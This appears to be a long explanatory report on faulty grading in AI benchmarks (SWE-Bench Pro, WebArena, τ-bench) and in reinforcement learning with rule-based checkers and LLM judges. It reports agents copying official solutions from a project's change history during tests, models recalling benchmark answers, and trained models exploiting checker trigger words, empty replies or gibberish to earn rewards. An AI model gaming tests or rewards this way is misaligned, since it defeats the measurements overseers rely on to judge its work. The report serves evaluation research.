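OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, had built Pro to be harder, with less contamination and fewer unclear tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial training data. Experts also rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests would use. In principle, this removes the fault in the Pylint task. OpenAI recommended Pro mainly because it appeared less contaminated. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution.

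In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after looking more closely at the tests. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

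OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups. Two of these, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are new names for narrow and wide tests. A third, misleading prompts, covers prompts that point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an example in which the prompt asks for a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

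Low-coverage tests, the fourth group, can instead let incomplete work pass because they check too little of what the prompt requests. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, the model must let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

### How models scored 80 percent with 30 percent of tasks broken

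The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of the increase came from changes in how evaluators ran the models. GPT-5, which set the initial top score of 23.3 percent, now scores 41.8 percent on Scale's leaderboard. But if models could not pass the broken tasks, no score should have gone much above 70 percent.

A score of 80.3 percent means 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed the rest of the broken tasks. The table gives the smallest number of broken tasks the model could have passed.

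| | Review by agents and a researcher | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no model could pass them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, but they explain only part of the excess. Even if the model passed every task in that group, by either count it also passed dozens of tasks whose tests were too strict or whose prompts were incomplete or misleading. The real number is probably higher, because a model that scores 80 percent is bound to fail some sound tasks too. If it passed 90 percent of the sound tasks and 30 percent of the benchmark was broken, the formula above gives r = 58 percent, so more than half of the broken tasks would have been passable in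 some way.

Guessing and memory account for some of these passes, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have attached notes about possible memorisation to their own Pro scores. The notes appeared in spring 2026, so the advantage for which OpenAI had recommended the benchmark was already in doubt. Some agents instead copied the official solution from the project's record of past changes, which was available to them during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June for this reason, several weeks before OpenAI's retraction.

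Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of grading error in Pro. It drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten combinations of models and settings three times on each, and had an LLM judge decide which patches solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected 24 percent of the correct patches and accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1 and 0.3 percent. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its LLM judge can also make mistakes.

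With a = 24 percent and b = 8.5 percent, J is 0.675 and the grader ceiling is 76 percent. A score of 80.3 percent would imply that the model had solved 106 percent of the tasks, which is impossible. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative, or the top model may have had a lower false-rejection rate than the models Datacurve tested. A model that guesses or remembers the details the tests expect has fewer correct patches rejected, so its ceiling is higher for reasons unrelated to its programming ability.

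### Independent checks and Scale AI's response

The first warning about Pro came within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. A critic who had used Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen tasks posted the results on a discussion forum and urged people not to switch. The audit found some overly strict tests, but the most common fault was that tests were too lenient. OpenAI's reviews found low coverage in only 4.1 to 9.4 percent of the benchmark. The results may differ because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures. Neither OpenAI review examined the 445 tasks that the filter left out. However, the forum audit was one person's work and depended heavily on a single model's judgement.

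One of its findings concerns a task from the software project Flipt, which involves a rule called "is not one of". The rule should be true when a value is missing from a list, but the original developers mistakenly made it behave the same as "is one of". The benchmark's tests preserve the mistake. They check whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and require the answer "false". A correct patch returns "true" and fails, so an agent cannot honestly pass this test.

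Another person audited the whole benchmark and concluded that models could not be expected to solve 15 to 24 percent of the tasks, because of ambiguities or tests that required exact names. The auditor reported the problem to the project and got no reply. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35 percent for overly strict tests alone. That figure is less certain than their 23 percent for SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of sound Pro tasks for measuring false alarms.

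Scale AI had already removed some outdated and unintended tests before the February recommendation, including some that passed only if the year was 2025, according to an update dated 9 February on its *SWE-Bench Pro* code page. But as of October 2026, the Scale Labs page still listed three stages of human checking and mentioned neither OpenAI's audit nor the independent ones. A summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for a 2026 machine-learning conference likewise states that an engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that a solution was possible. The engineers may well have intended to do this, but the Flipt task still passed their review.

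Ding's results suggest that how developers build a benchmark matters more than adding more checks at the end. In benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary, at least a third of the tasks had tests that relied on unstated details. Almost no tasks had this problem in benchmarks whose developers had screened for it or had written the tasks to fit their tests. Removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone shifted scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking largely unchanged. The ranking of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified is more sensitive to such changes because only 43 tasks separate the first entry from the last.

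Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the overall results of both audits without saying which tasks it had judged to be broken. Other researchers therefore can't remove those tasks and recalculate old scores, or check whether a model with a surprisingly high score did unusually well on them.

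## WebArena: string checks on web agents compared with human review

A benchmark for coding agents can run the code, but the grader of a web agent has to judge from a short reply, a final page and perhaps some changed records whether the agent did what the user asked. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab, and added a map and an offline Wikipedia. They wrote 812 tasks for these sites and graded agents' attempts with five kinds of check, four of which compare strings.

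| Check | Example task | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The reply is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| Must-include | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The reply contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges that the reply means the same as "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
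| Final address | Open the code changes that await the user's review | The browser ends at one exact GitLab address |
| Page state | Ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York | The newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

String checks like these can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Exact match rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones", much as it rejected correct short answers in AusClinBench. The forum check rejects a post with the question "Do I need a car in New York City?" but accepts one with the claim that nobody needs a car in NYC. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass a must-include check by copying out the website's contents. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for operating computers, counts 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks in WebArena. The agent's developers also corrected 71 tasks whose labels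 had faults ranging from typos to serious logical inconsistencies.

Fuzzy match uses GPT-4 to compare answers, so it should accept "2:58" for "2h58min". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. It also made no mistakes on 1,800 program-generated dates and durations in various formats, but the wrong answers in that test were random, which makes them easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues found a harder case, a task that asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. Fuzzy match accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes and 8 minutes, which total 53, although the reference answer is 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's matching overstate performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

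An agent that does nothing passes 4.4 percent of WebArena. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website does not give, and the grader accepts an empty reply as well as the expected "N/A". Google's text-bison-001, one of the language models in the original study, scored only 5.05 percent. When the prompt told GPT-4 to answer "N/A" for impossible tasks, it wrongly gave up on 54.9 percent of the possible ones. Removing that instruction raised its score from 11.70 to 14.41 percent.

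An agent that does nothing scores much higher on the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. A customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, apply the airline's rules and refuse. For such tasks the grader checks only that the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o. Because the database really is in the correct state, they treat this as a failure of task validity, meaning that an agent can pass without knowing any ticketing rules.

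### Reviewing every recorded failure

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) found many errors in the opposite direction. The audit ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, and people reviewed every run that the original WebArena grader had failed.

The model worked in four settings, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions per task and either with or without a written guide. The guide describes useful menus, required fields and points to check, but is not supposed to give the answer. In all four settings, the harness kept a running memory of what the model had verified and what it still had to do.

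| Setting | Passed by the grader | Successful after review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The human review found 47 successful runs that the grader had rejected, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. If every run the grader passed was a real success, the grader rejected 47 of 239 successful runs, or about 20 percent. At that rate, an agent that completed every task would score about 80 percent.

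The reviewers followed fixed rules of evidence because a sympathetic reader can find signs of success in almost any long run. They gave most weight to the state of the website and any task-specific records, followed by screenshots from before and after each action, then the log of whether actions had worked, and then the final answer. The model's own memory counted least and could never outweigh what the website showed. For each failure they overturned, reviewers recorded the rule that applied and the evidence for it. They accepted four grounds for overturning a failure: an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra text, a different order when the task did not specify one, and a completed change to the website that a string comparison had missed.

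Reviewers never overturned a failure because the agent had intended to do something or had filled in part of a form. They also rejected answers that the agent had inferred without evidence from a page, and successes recorded in its memory that were inconsistent with the website. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but stopped before running the report. Reviewers upheld the failure even though the agent's memory recorded substantial progress.

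Other cases are harder to judge. One task asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By its fourth action, the agent had found the answer of about three hours and 24 minutes, but it then issued malformed final actions before exiting correctly, and the harness recorded an execution error. Gan and colleagues regard the browsing as successful, though a strict benchmark designer could blame the model for the malformed actions. Only ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer, so most of the corrections rest on one person's judgement.

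### Comparisons that changed after the review

The share of successes that the grader rejected ranged from 16 to 25 percent across settings. A constant share would have shrunk the differences between settings without changing their direction. Without the guide, the score fell from 49 to 43 tasks when the limit rose from 15 to 25 actions. After the review, it fell only from 58 to 57. The other five tasks of the apparent drop came from the grader, which had wrongly rejected nine runs at the lower limit and 14 at the higher one.

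A developer who trusted the original scores might have concluded that extra actions confuse the model and kept the limit at 15. Longer runs may well give a model more chances to reach a valid result and then take a final action that the grader can't match, but the difference between nine and 14 is also small enough to be chance. Gan and colleagues caution that the two limits are not directly comparable, so the corrected figures don't prove that ten extra actions make no difference either.

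Grading errors also masked a possible benefit of the guide. With 15 actions, the model passed 49 tasks with or without the guide, but after the review the totals were 61 with it and 58 without it. With 25 actions, the errors exaggerated the benefit, which fell from eight tasks to six after the review, so no single correction factor would fix both comparisons.

The corrected scores still don't show that the guide works. With 15 actions, the model solved eight tasks only with the guide and five only without it. If the guide made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58 percent of the time. With 25 actions, the split was 20 to 14 (p = 0.39), so neither result is statistically significant. Gan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.549 for the first test, which fits the seven-to-four split among the 143 tasks that had a guide, but the conclusion is the same. The model also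 ran only once per task in each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

They see stronger evidence in the number of actions. On the 20 tasks that the model solved only with the guide at the higher limit, the average fell from 15.0 actions to 8.9. But the model had failed all 20 without the guide, and failed runs tend to be long. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that one small model's failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as its successful ones. So the average would fall somewhat even if the guide did nothing.

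### Failures that the review confirmed

The reviewers upheld 421 of the 468 recorded failures, or 90 percent. In the most successful setting, with the guide and 25 actions, 102 failures remained, and the reviewers gave each one a main cause. The most common was a scrolling loop, in which the model scrolled up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. This happened in 32 runs. In 13 runs the model answered before it had the evidence it needed, and in another 13 it ran out of actions before it reached the right page. Eight runs ended with an unfinished form or edit, for example because the model never pressed the save button. In six runs it chose a similar but wrong item, person, date or number.

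These are model errors, and a more flexible string check should not accept them. Nine other runs are harder to classify because the model issued commands that the browser software could not execute. That is a model error if the prompt explained the format, but a different harness might have prevented it.

The model's memory was a poor guide to success. In 18 of the 102 failed runs, the model recorded the task as at least 80 percent complete, and in seven of those it recorded full completion. Reviewers measured actual progress by splitting each task into smaller goals and checking these against evidence from the website. In 40 failed runs where the model used up all its actions and there was enough evidence to analyse, the highest progress at any point averaged 56 percent. Eight of these runs reached at least 80 percent, but none met every goal.

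Even so, the corrected score of 38 percent probably understates what such a model can do on these websites. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, an older model, scored 60.1 percent with a different harness on WebArena-Verified, a revision of the full benchmark. The tasks and grading also differ, so the harness may not explain the whole gap, though it made a large difference on CORE-Bench.

### The runs that nobody reviewed

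Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their correction could only raise the scores. *AgentRewardBench*, by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), compares automatic verdicts on web agents with human ones for both accepted and rejected runs, so it suggests what Gan and colleagues might have found if they had also reviewed the accepted runs.

Rule-based graders had a recall of 55.9 percent, so they missed almost half of the runs that people judged successful. Of the runs that the rules accepted, 83.8 percent were successful, a figure called precision. Together the two figures show how far the rules distort a success rate. Both count the correctly accepted runs, recall as a share of successful runs and precision as a share of accepted ones, so dividing one by the other leaves

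recall / precision = accepted runs / successful runs

For the rules, this ratio is 0.559 / 0.838, or 0.67, so the success rate measured with them was about two-thirds of the rate from human review. The rules also ranked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the wrong order.

Replacing the rules with an LLM judge mostly led to the opposite mistake, an overstated success rate. None of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70 percent, so at least 30 percent of the runs each one accepted were failures. A judge overstates the success rate whenever its recall is higher than its precision, which was true of most of them.

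The grader accepted 192 runs across the four settings of the WebArena-Lite audit. If 16 percent of them were really failures, as with the rules in *AgentRewardBench*, the one-sided review missed about 31 false acceptances, enough to offset most of the 47 recovered successes. This estimate is rough because the agents and many of the tasks were different. *Environment Maps* (2026), a study of how agents can store knowledge about websites, did find false acceptances with separate checks for each task, as in the original WebArena. The checks passed some runs with formatting errors or invented information, which the researchers discovered only by inspecting the full record of network traffic.

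### What WebArena-Verified changed

WebArena-Verified, a revision by the software company ServiceNow, makes that network record part of the grading. *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an audit of all 812 tasks, which repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. The installable package was released in January 2026 (*A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, 2026). Gan and colleagues used the original grader, so the 47 false rejections they found don't show how well the revised one works.

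According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, agents now answer in a JSON form. The agent must state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page, give a status, and list any data in a separate field. Specific codes such as "not found" and "permission denied" replace the single reply "N/A", and an empty reply is invalid. The grader converts the data to a standard format for its type, so that "Jan" and "January" become the same month, and then requires an exact match.

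For navigation and changes to a website, the grader reads the recorded requests between the browser and the server. The original checks often looked for particular elements on a page. Browser tasks in OSWorld relied on the same kind of check and broke when real websites changed. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* lists as another advantage that researchers can regrade a recorded run later without access to the websites.

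The form can also expose false acceptances. If a task asks for data and the agent opens the right page but never reports what is on it, the original grader passes the agent because it checks only the page, while the new one fails it. However, an agent can complete a task and still fail because it mislabeled the kind of work it did. Current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, as ServiceNow notes, but they must also choose the right label.

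The revision also removes the LLM judge, which meant rewriting some tasks. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that tasks with structured answers now name the fields the agent must return. Open-ended tasks needed larger changes. One originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. Changes like this make grading more reliable, because a program can check the answer exactly, but the new tasks test a narrower ability. In this example, the agent no longer has to read the reviews and decide which complaints matter.

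The published evidence that the revision works is thin. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11 percent fewer false rejections, based on a single baseline agent. If this is a relative reduction, most of the false rejections remained. Scores also need a version number, because the subset of hard tasks grew from 137 in the workshop paper to 258 in the later release.

Missing test materials can also limit scores, regardless of how answers are matched. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to access the web, used WebArena-Verified in October 2026 but left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the required copy of Wikipedia was no longer available for download. Counting those tasks as failures would have limited a perfect agent to 97.2 percent.

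## Training on a checker that rejects correct answers

In the cases so far, a false rejection lowered a model's score but didn't change the model. Developers also use rule-based graders to train models, and a rejected answer then changes what the model writes in future. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a problem several times, and a program called a checker or verifier compares each answer with the reference answer. Training then makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

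The usual way to calculate the change is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the software samples a group of responses, often eight, and gives each one a reward r of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Each response then receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, but two of the six use a notation that the checker can't parse.

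| Responses | Advantage with an accurate checker | Advantage with the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, readable notation | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Two correct, unreadable notation | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| Two wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 |

With an accurate checker, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct response gets a normalized reward of 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58. With the faulty checker, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two rejected correct responses drop to −1, the same as the wrong answers, which are penalized less than they would be with an accurate checker. The model therefore learns to prefer notation that the checker accepts.

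The model still learns some mathematics. The six correct responses have an average advantage of +0.33, against −1 for the wrong ones, so the update favours correct answers overall. Without division by the standard deviation, the average gap between correct and wrong responses would be 1 with the accurate checker and 0.67 with the faulty one. That 0.67 is J, the share of a real difference in quality that survives grading, since the checker rejects a third of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further here, to 0.58 of what the accurate checker would give.

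If the checker rejects every response in a group, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This does the most harm on hard problems. When only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is +2.65 with an accurate checker, but a single false rejection sets all eight advantages to 0.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

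Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three widely used mathematics checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, had language models answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether each response agreed with the reference answer. To test GPT-4o's judgments, two people labelled 1,000 examples, and their labels closely matched. The checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, so almost everything they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower. The table gives results for responses from one strong reasoning model.

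| Checker | Average recall in mathematics | Recall in general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl, mostly string matching | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math, reads LaTeX formulas | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify, reads LaTeX formulas | 0.93 | 0.47 |

In one example, the model gave an angle as 45° and the reference answer was π/4. These recall figures cover only mistakes in matching, because GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. If the reference answer was wrong, a correct response that contradicted it counted as wrong.

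In a much larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined responses that a checker had rejected. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 responses that put an answer in the required box but failed a common rule-based checker. Two language models regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one grading mistake.

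The 38.5 percent is a share of recorded failures, so it doesn't conflict with the much smaller error rates that Huang and colleagues found. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses had a readable box, and the ones the checker accepted were correct, the checker rejected about 10 percent of correct answers. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

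Better models may suffer more from these errors. Huang and colleagues found that recall averaged 0.92 on answers from two strong reasoning models, lower than on answers from the weaker models they tested. They explain that strong models solve more of the problems with complicated answers, which fixed rules are worse at comparing. But the pattern comes from only a few models, and the stronger ones also wrote much longer reasoning, so their style may be part of the cause.

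### Training with and without the repair

Xu and colleagues also counted the groups of responses from which a model learned nothing. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to about half of the problems, but the language models rejected every response to only 35 percent. So about three in ten of the groups that the checker rejected entirely contained at least one correct response. Xin found that checker errors cluster within a problem, which makes such groups more common than they would be if the errors were independent.

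To correct the rewards, the researchers trained a small language model, TinyV, to detect false rejections. The rule-based checker grades every response first, and TinyV rechecks only those it rejects, which adds 6 percent to training time. They then trained two models on 5,000 problems, once with the rule-based checker alone and once with TinyV added. The table gives the final scores in percent.

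| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The two models gain an average of 2.6 and 2.8 points, mostly on HardVerify-Math, a test the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to compare. Without that test, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose ones on which false rejections had occurred.

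The three standard tests may understate TinyV's benefit, however, because the researchers graded them with the same rule-based checker that had supplied the rewards in the comparison runs. Rewards from that checker alone favored the notation it accepts, while TinyV also rewarded other notations. For HardVerify-Math, the researchers used a language model as the grader.

A developer could instead avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers, but this can also hurt performance. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions, it scored 53.0 percent on HardVerify-Math, below the 58.6 percent it reached when trained on harder-to-check questions with a faulty checker.

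Huang and colleagues found a similar gain with a different checker and training set. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 percent on six mathematics tests when they trained it with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3 percent when a small language model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected during training. In general science, where Math-Verify had a recall of only 0.47, rechecking added 3.6 points. Their evaluation curves suggest that longer training with Math-Verify alone would not have closed the gap.

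These effects are modest, given that the checkers reject a tenth to a half of correct answers. The worked example suggests that this is because the update usually still points in the right direction as long as a group contains some accepted correct answers.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies published up to September 2026, the damage from checker errors depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs. Random errors, which don't depend on what the response looks like, mostly slow a model's progress because it can't learn to cause or avoid them. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information, and below zero the model learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on code generation matched this prediction, except that false acceptances did more harm than false rejections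 at the same J. At J = 0.3, training led to a score of 16.0 with a checker that mostly made false rejections and 14.6 with one that mostly made false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with accurate rewards.

A false acceptance that the model can trigger is more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write it, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with an accurate checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought too little reward.

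GRPO helps explain how a model starts to exploit a checker's false acceptances. If seven wrong responses fail and one passes because of a trigger word, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, just as a lone correct answer would. The model then uses the word more often and gets more rewards. But it must first produce the trigger by chance, which a weak model may never do, and some false acceptances have no trigger that a model can reproduce. In one of the surveyed experiments, gaps in a set of code tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

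How much noise is tolerable is harder to say. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected give very different answers:

| Errors introduced | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Rewards reversed for up to 15% of whole groups | Best result within 2 points of the error-free run |
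| Rewards reversed for 10% of single responses | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Random reversals with a fixed training length and no clipping | Loss of 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Reference answers replaced by the model's own wrong answers, on 10% to 100% of questions | Loss of 1.5 to 9.8 points |

J can't explain both of the first two rows. Reversing 40 percent of Qwen's rewards gives a J of 0.2, and reversing 30 percent of Llama's gives 0.4, so Llama should have learned faster.

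The difference between the third and fourth rows probably comes from how GRPO compares responses. If a model gets all eight responses right, reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the group provides no training signal, just as it would with the correct rewards. Reversing only one makes that correct response look much worse than the other seven, so training discourages it.

The result in the fifth row depends on the training set-up. Restoring clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model, recovered about 6 points in a short test. The errors in the last row are not random, because the checker rewards wrong answers that the model already tends to give.

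Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the contradictions disappear once researchers separate these kinds of error. Some practical advice still conflicts. One group recommends avoiding false acceptances above all, while another recommends maximizing J, which weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

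### Why a language-model judge is not a simple cure

An LLM judge that replaces the rules can recognize that 45° equals π/4, but judges tend to make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, was therefore 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge.

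Models can also learn to produce wrong responses that a judge accepts. In one experiment, the judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and after training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses.

A hybrid checker limits this exposure by applying the rules first and sending the judge only the answers they reject, as with TinyV. This saves computing time and keeps the judge from rejecting correct answers that the rules accepted. On one mathematics training set, the hybrid that Huang and colleagues used raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968, while precision fell only from 0.995 to 0.986.

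However, the rules don't protect against a response that fools the judge. The hybrid accepts an answer if either part does, so a nonsense answer that fails the rules goes to the judge and can still earn a reward. Huang and colleagues saw this happen after they fine-tuned their judge on 20,000 labelled examples to improve it. On the difficult answers that rules reject, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, so a developer comparing the two judges on stored responses would have chosen the new one.

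The new judge did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same responses fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Even its best version before the collapse averaged 55.6 percent, barely above the 55.0 percent from rules alone. On a second mathematics set, training with the new judge led to a lower score than training with the rules (55.5 against 58.7 percent). In general science, the model ended at 35.9 percent, slightly below its score of 36.4 percent before training.

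Testing a judge with nonsense answers only partly predicts what will happen in training. The original judge accepted empty symbols in 23.6 percent of such tests, yet the model trained with it did not exploit this fault. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find it, in which case a stronger one might. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model accepted 38 percent of wrong answers that came with an explanation.

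Training worked better with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first, so a nonsense answer has no chain of reasoning to derail. During training, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the model showed no sign of exploiting the judge. This was a single run, though, and GPT-4o might make some of the same mistakes as xVerify.

Another approach is to keep the rule-based checker and correct for its average error. Researchers can send a sample of about 10 percent of the rejections to a small judge model, use its verdicts to estimate the false-rejection rate, and adjust the training updates for that rate. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where rejections depended on the answer's format. The correction failed when errors in the reference answers matched the mistakes of the model being trained.

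Better judges have brought smaller gains in training than their accuracy would suggest. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on stored responses, but in its developers' own training test it added only 0.8 points. This may be partly because models learn to work around false rejections. They put the answer in a box when the checker looks for one, and in one experiment a model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English answers.

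### Format learning mistaken for better reasoning

A model that learns to satisfy the checker will also score higher on any test that uses a similar grader, even if its mathematics is no better. Suppose the grader accepts no wrong answers. Let q₀ and q₁ be the model's true accuracy before and after training, and a₀ and a₁ the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects. The measured gain is then

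(1 − a₁)(q₁ − q₀) + q₀(a₀ − a₁)

Training against a checker that rejects correct answers can raise a model's score through better answers or better formatting. If true accuracy stays at 60 percent while the share of correct answers rejected falls from 40 to 5 percent, the score rises from 36 to 57 percent. A results table would show a 21-point gain that came entirely from formatting.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in their essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025) that something like this had inflated several well-known results. They compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with scores for the same models, before that training, in official releases or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than those sources did. Possible reasons included poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling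 settings and prompts that did not show the model what format to use.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual rewards and then with several that should have taught it little or nothing. One rewarded any response with something in a box, another rewarded responses at random, and a third rewarded only answers known to be wrong. Every version improved the model's score on MATH-500. The paper reports a starting score of 49.4 percent, but the essay cites 64.3 percent from a separate evaluation of the same model, and two other papers report figures similar to the higher one. The last column of the table shows how much of each gain would remain with the higher starting score.

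| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Answers known to be wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
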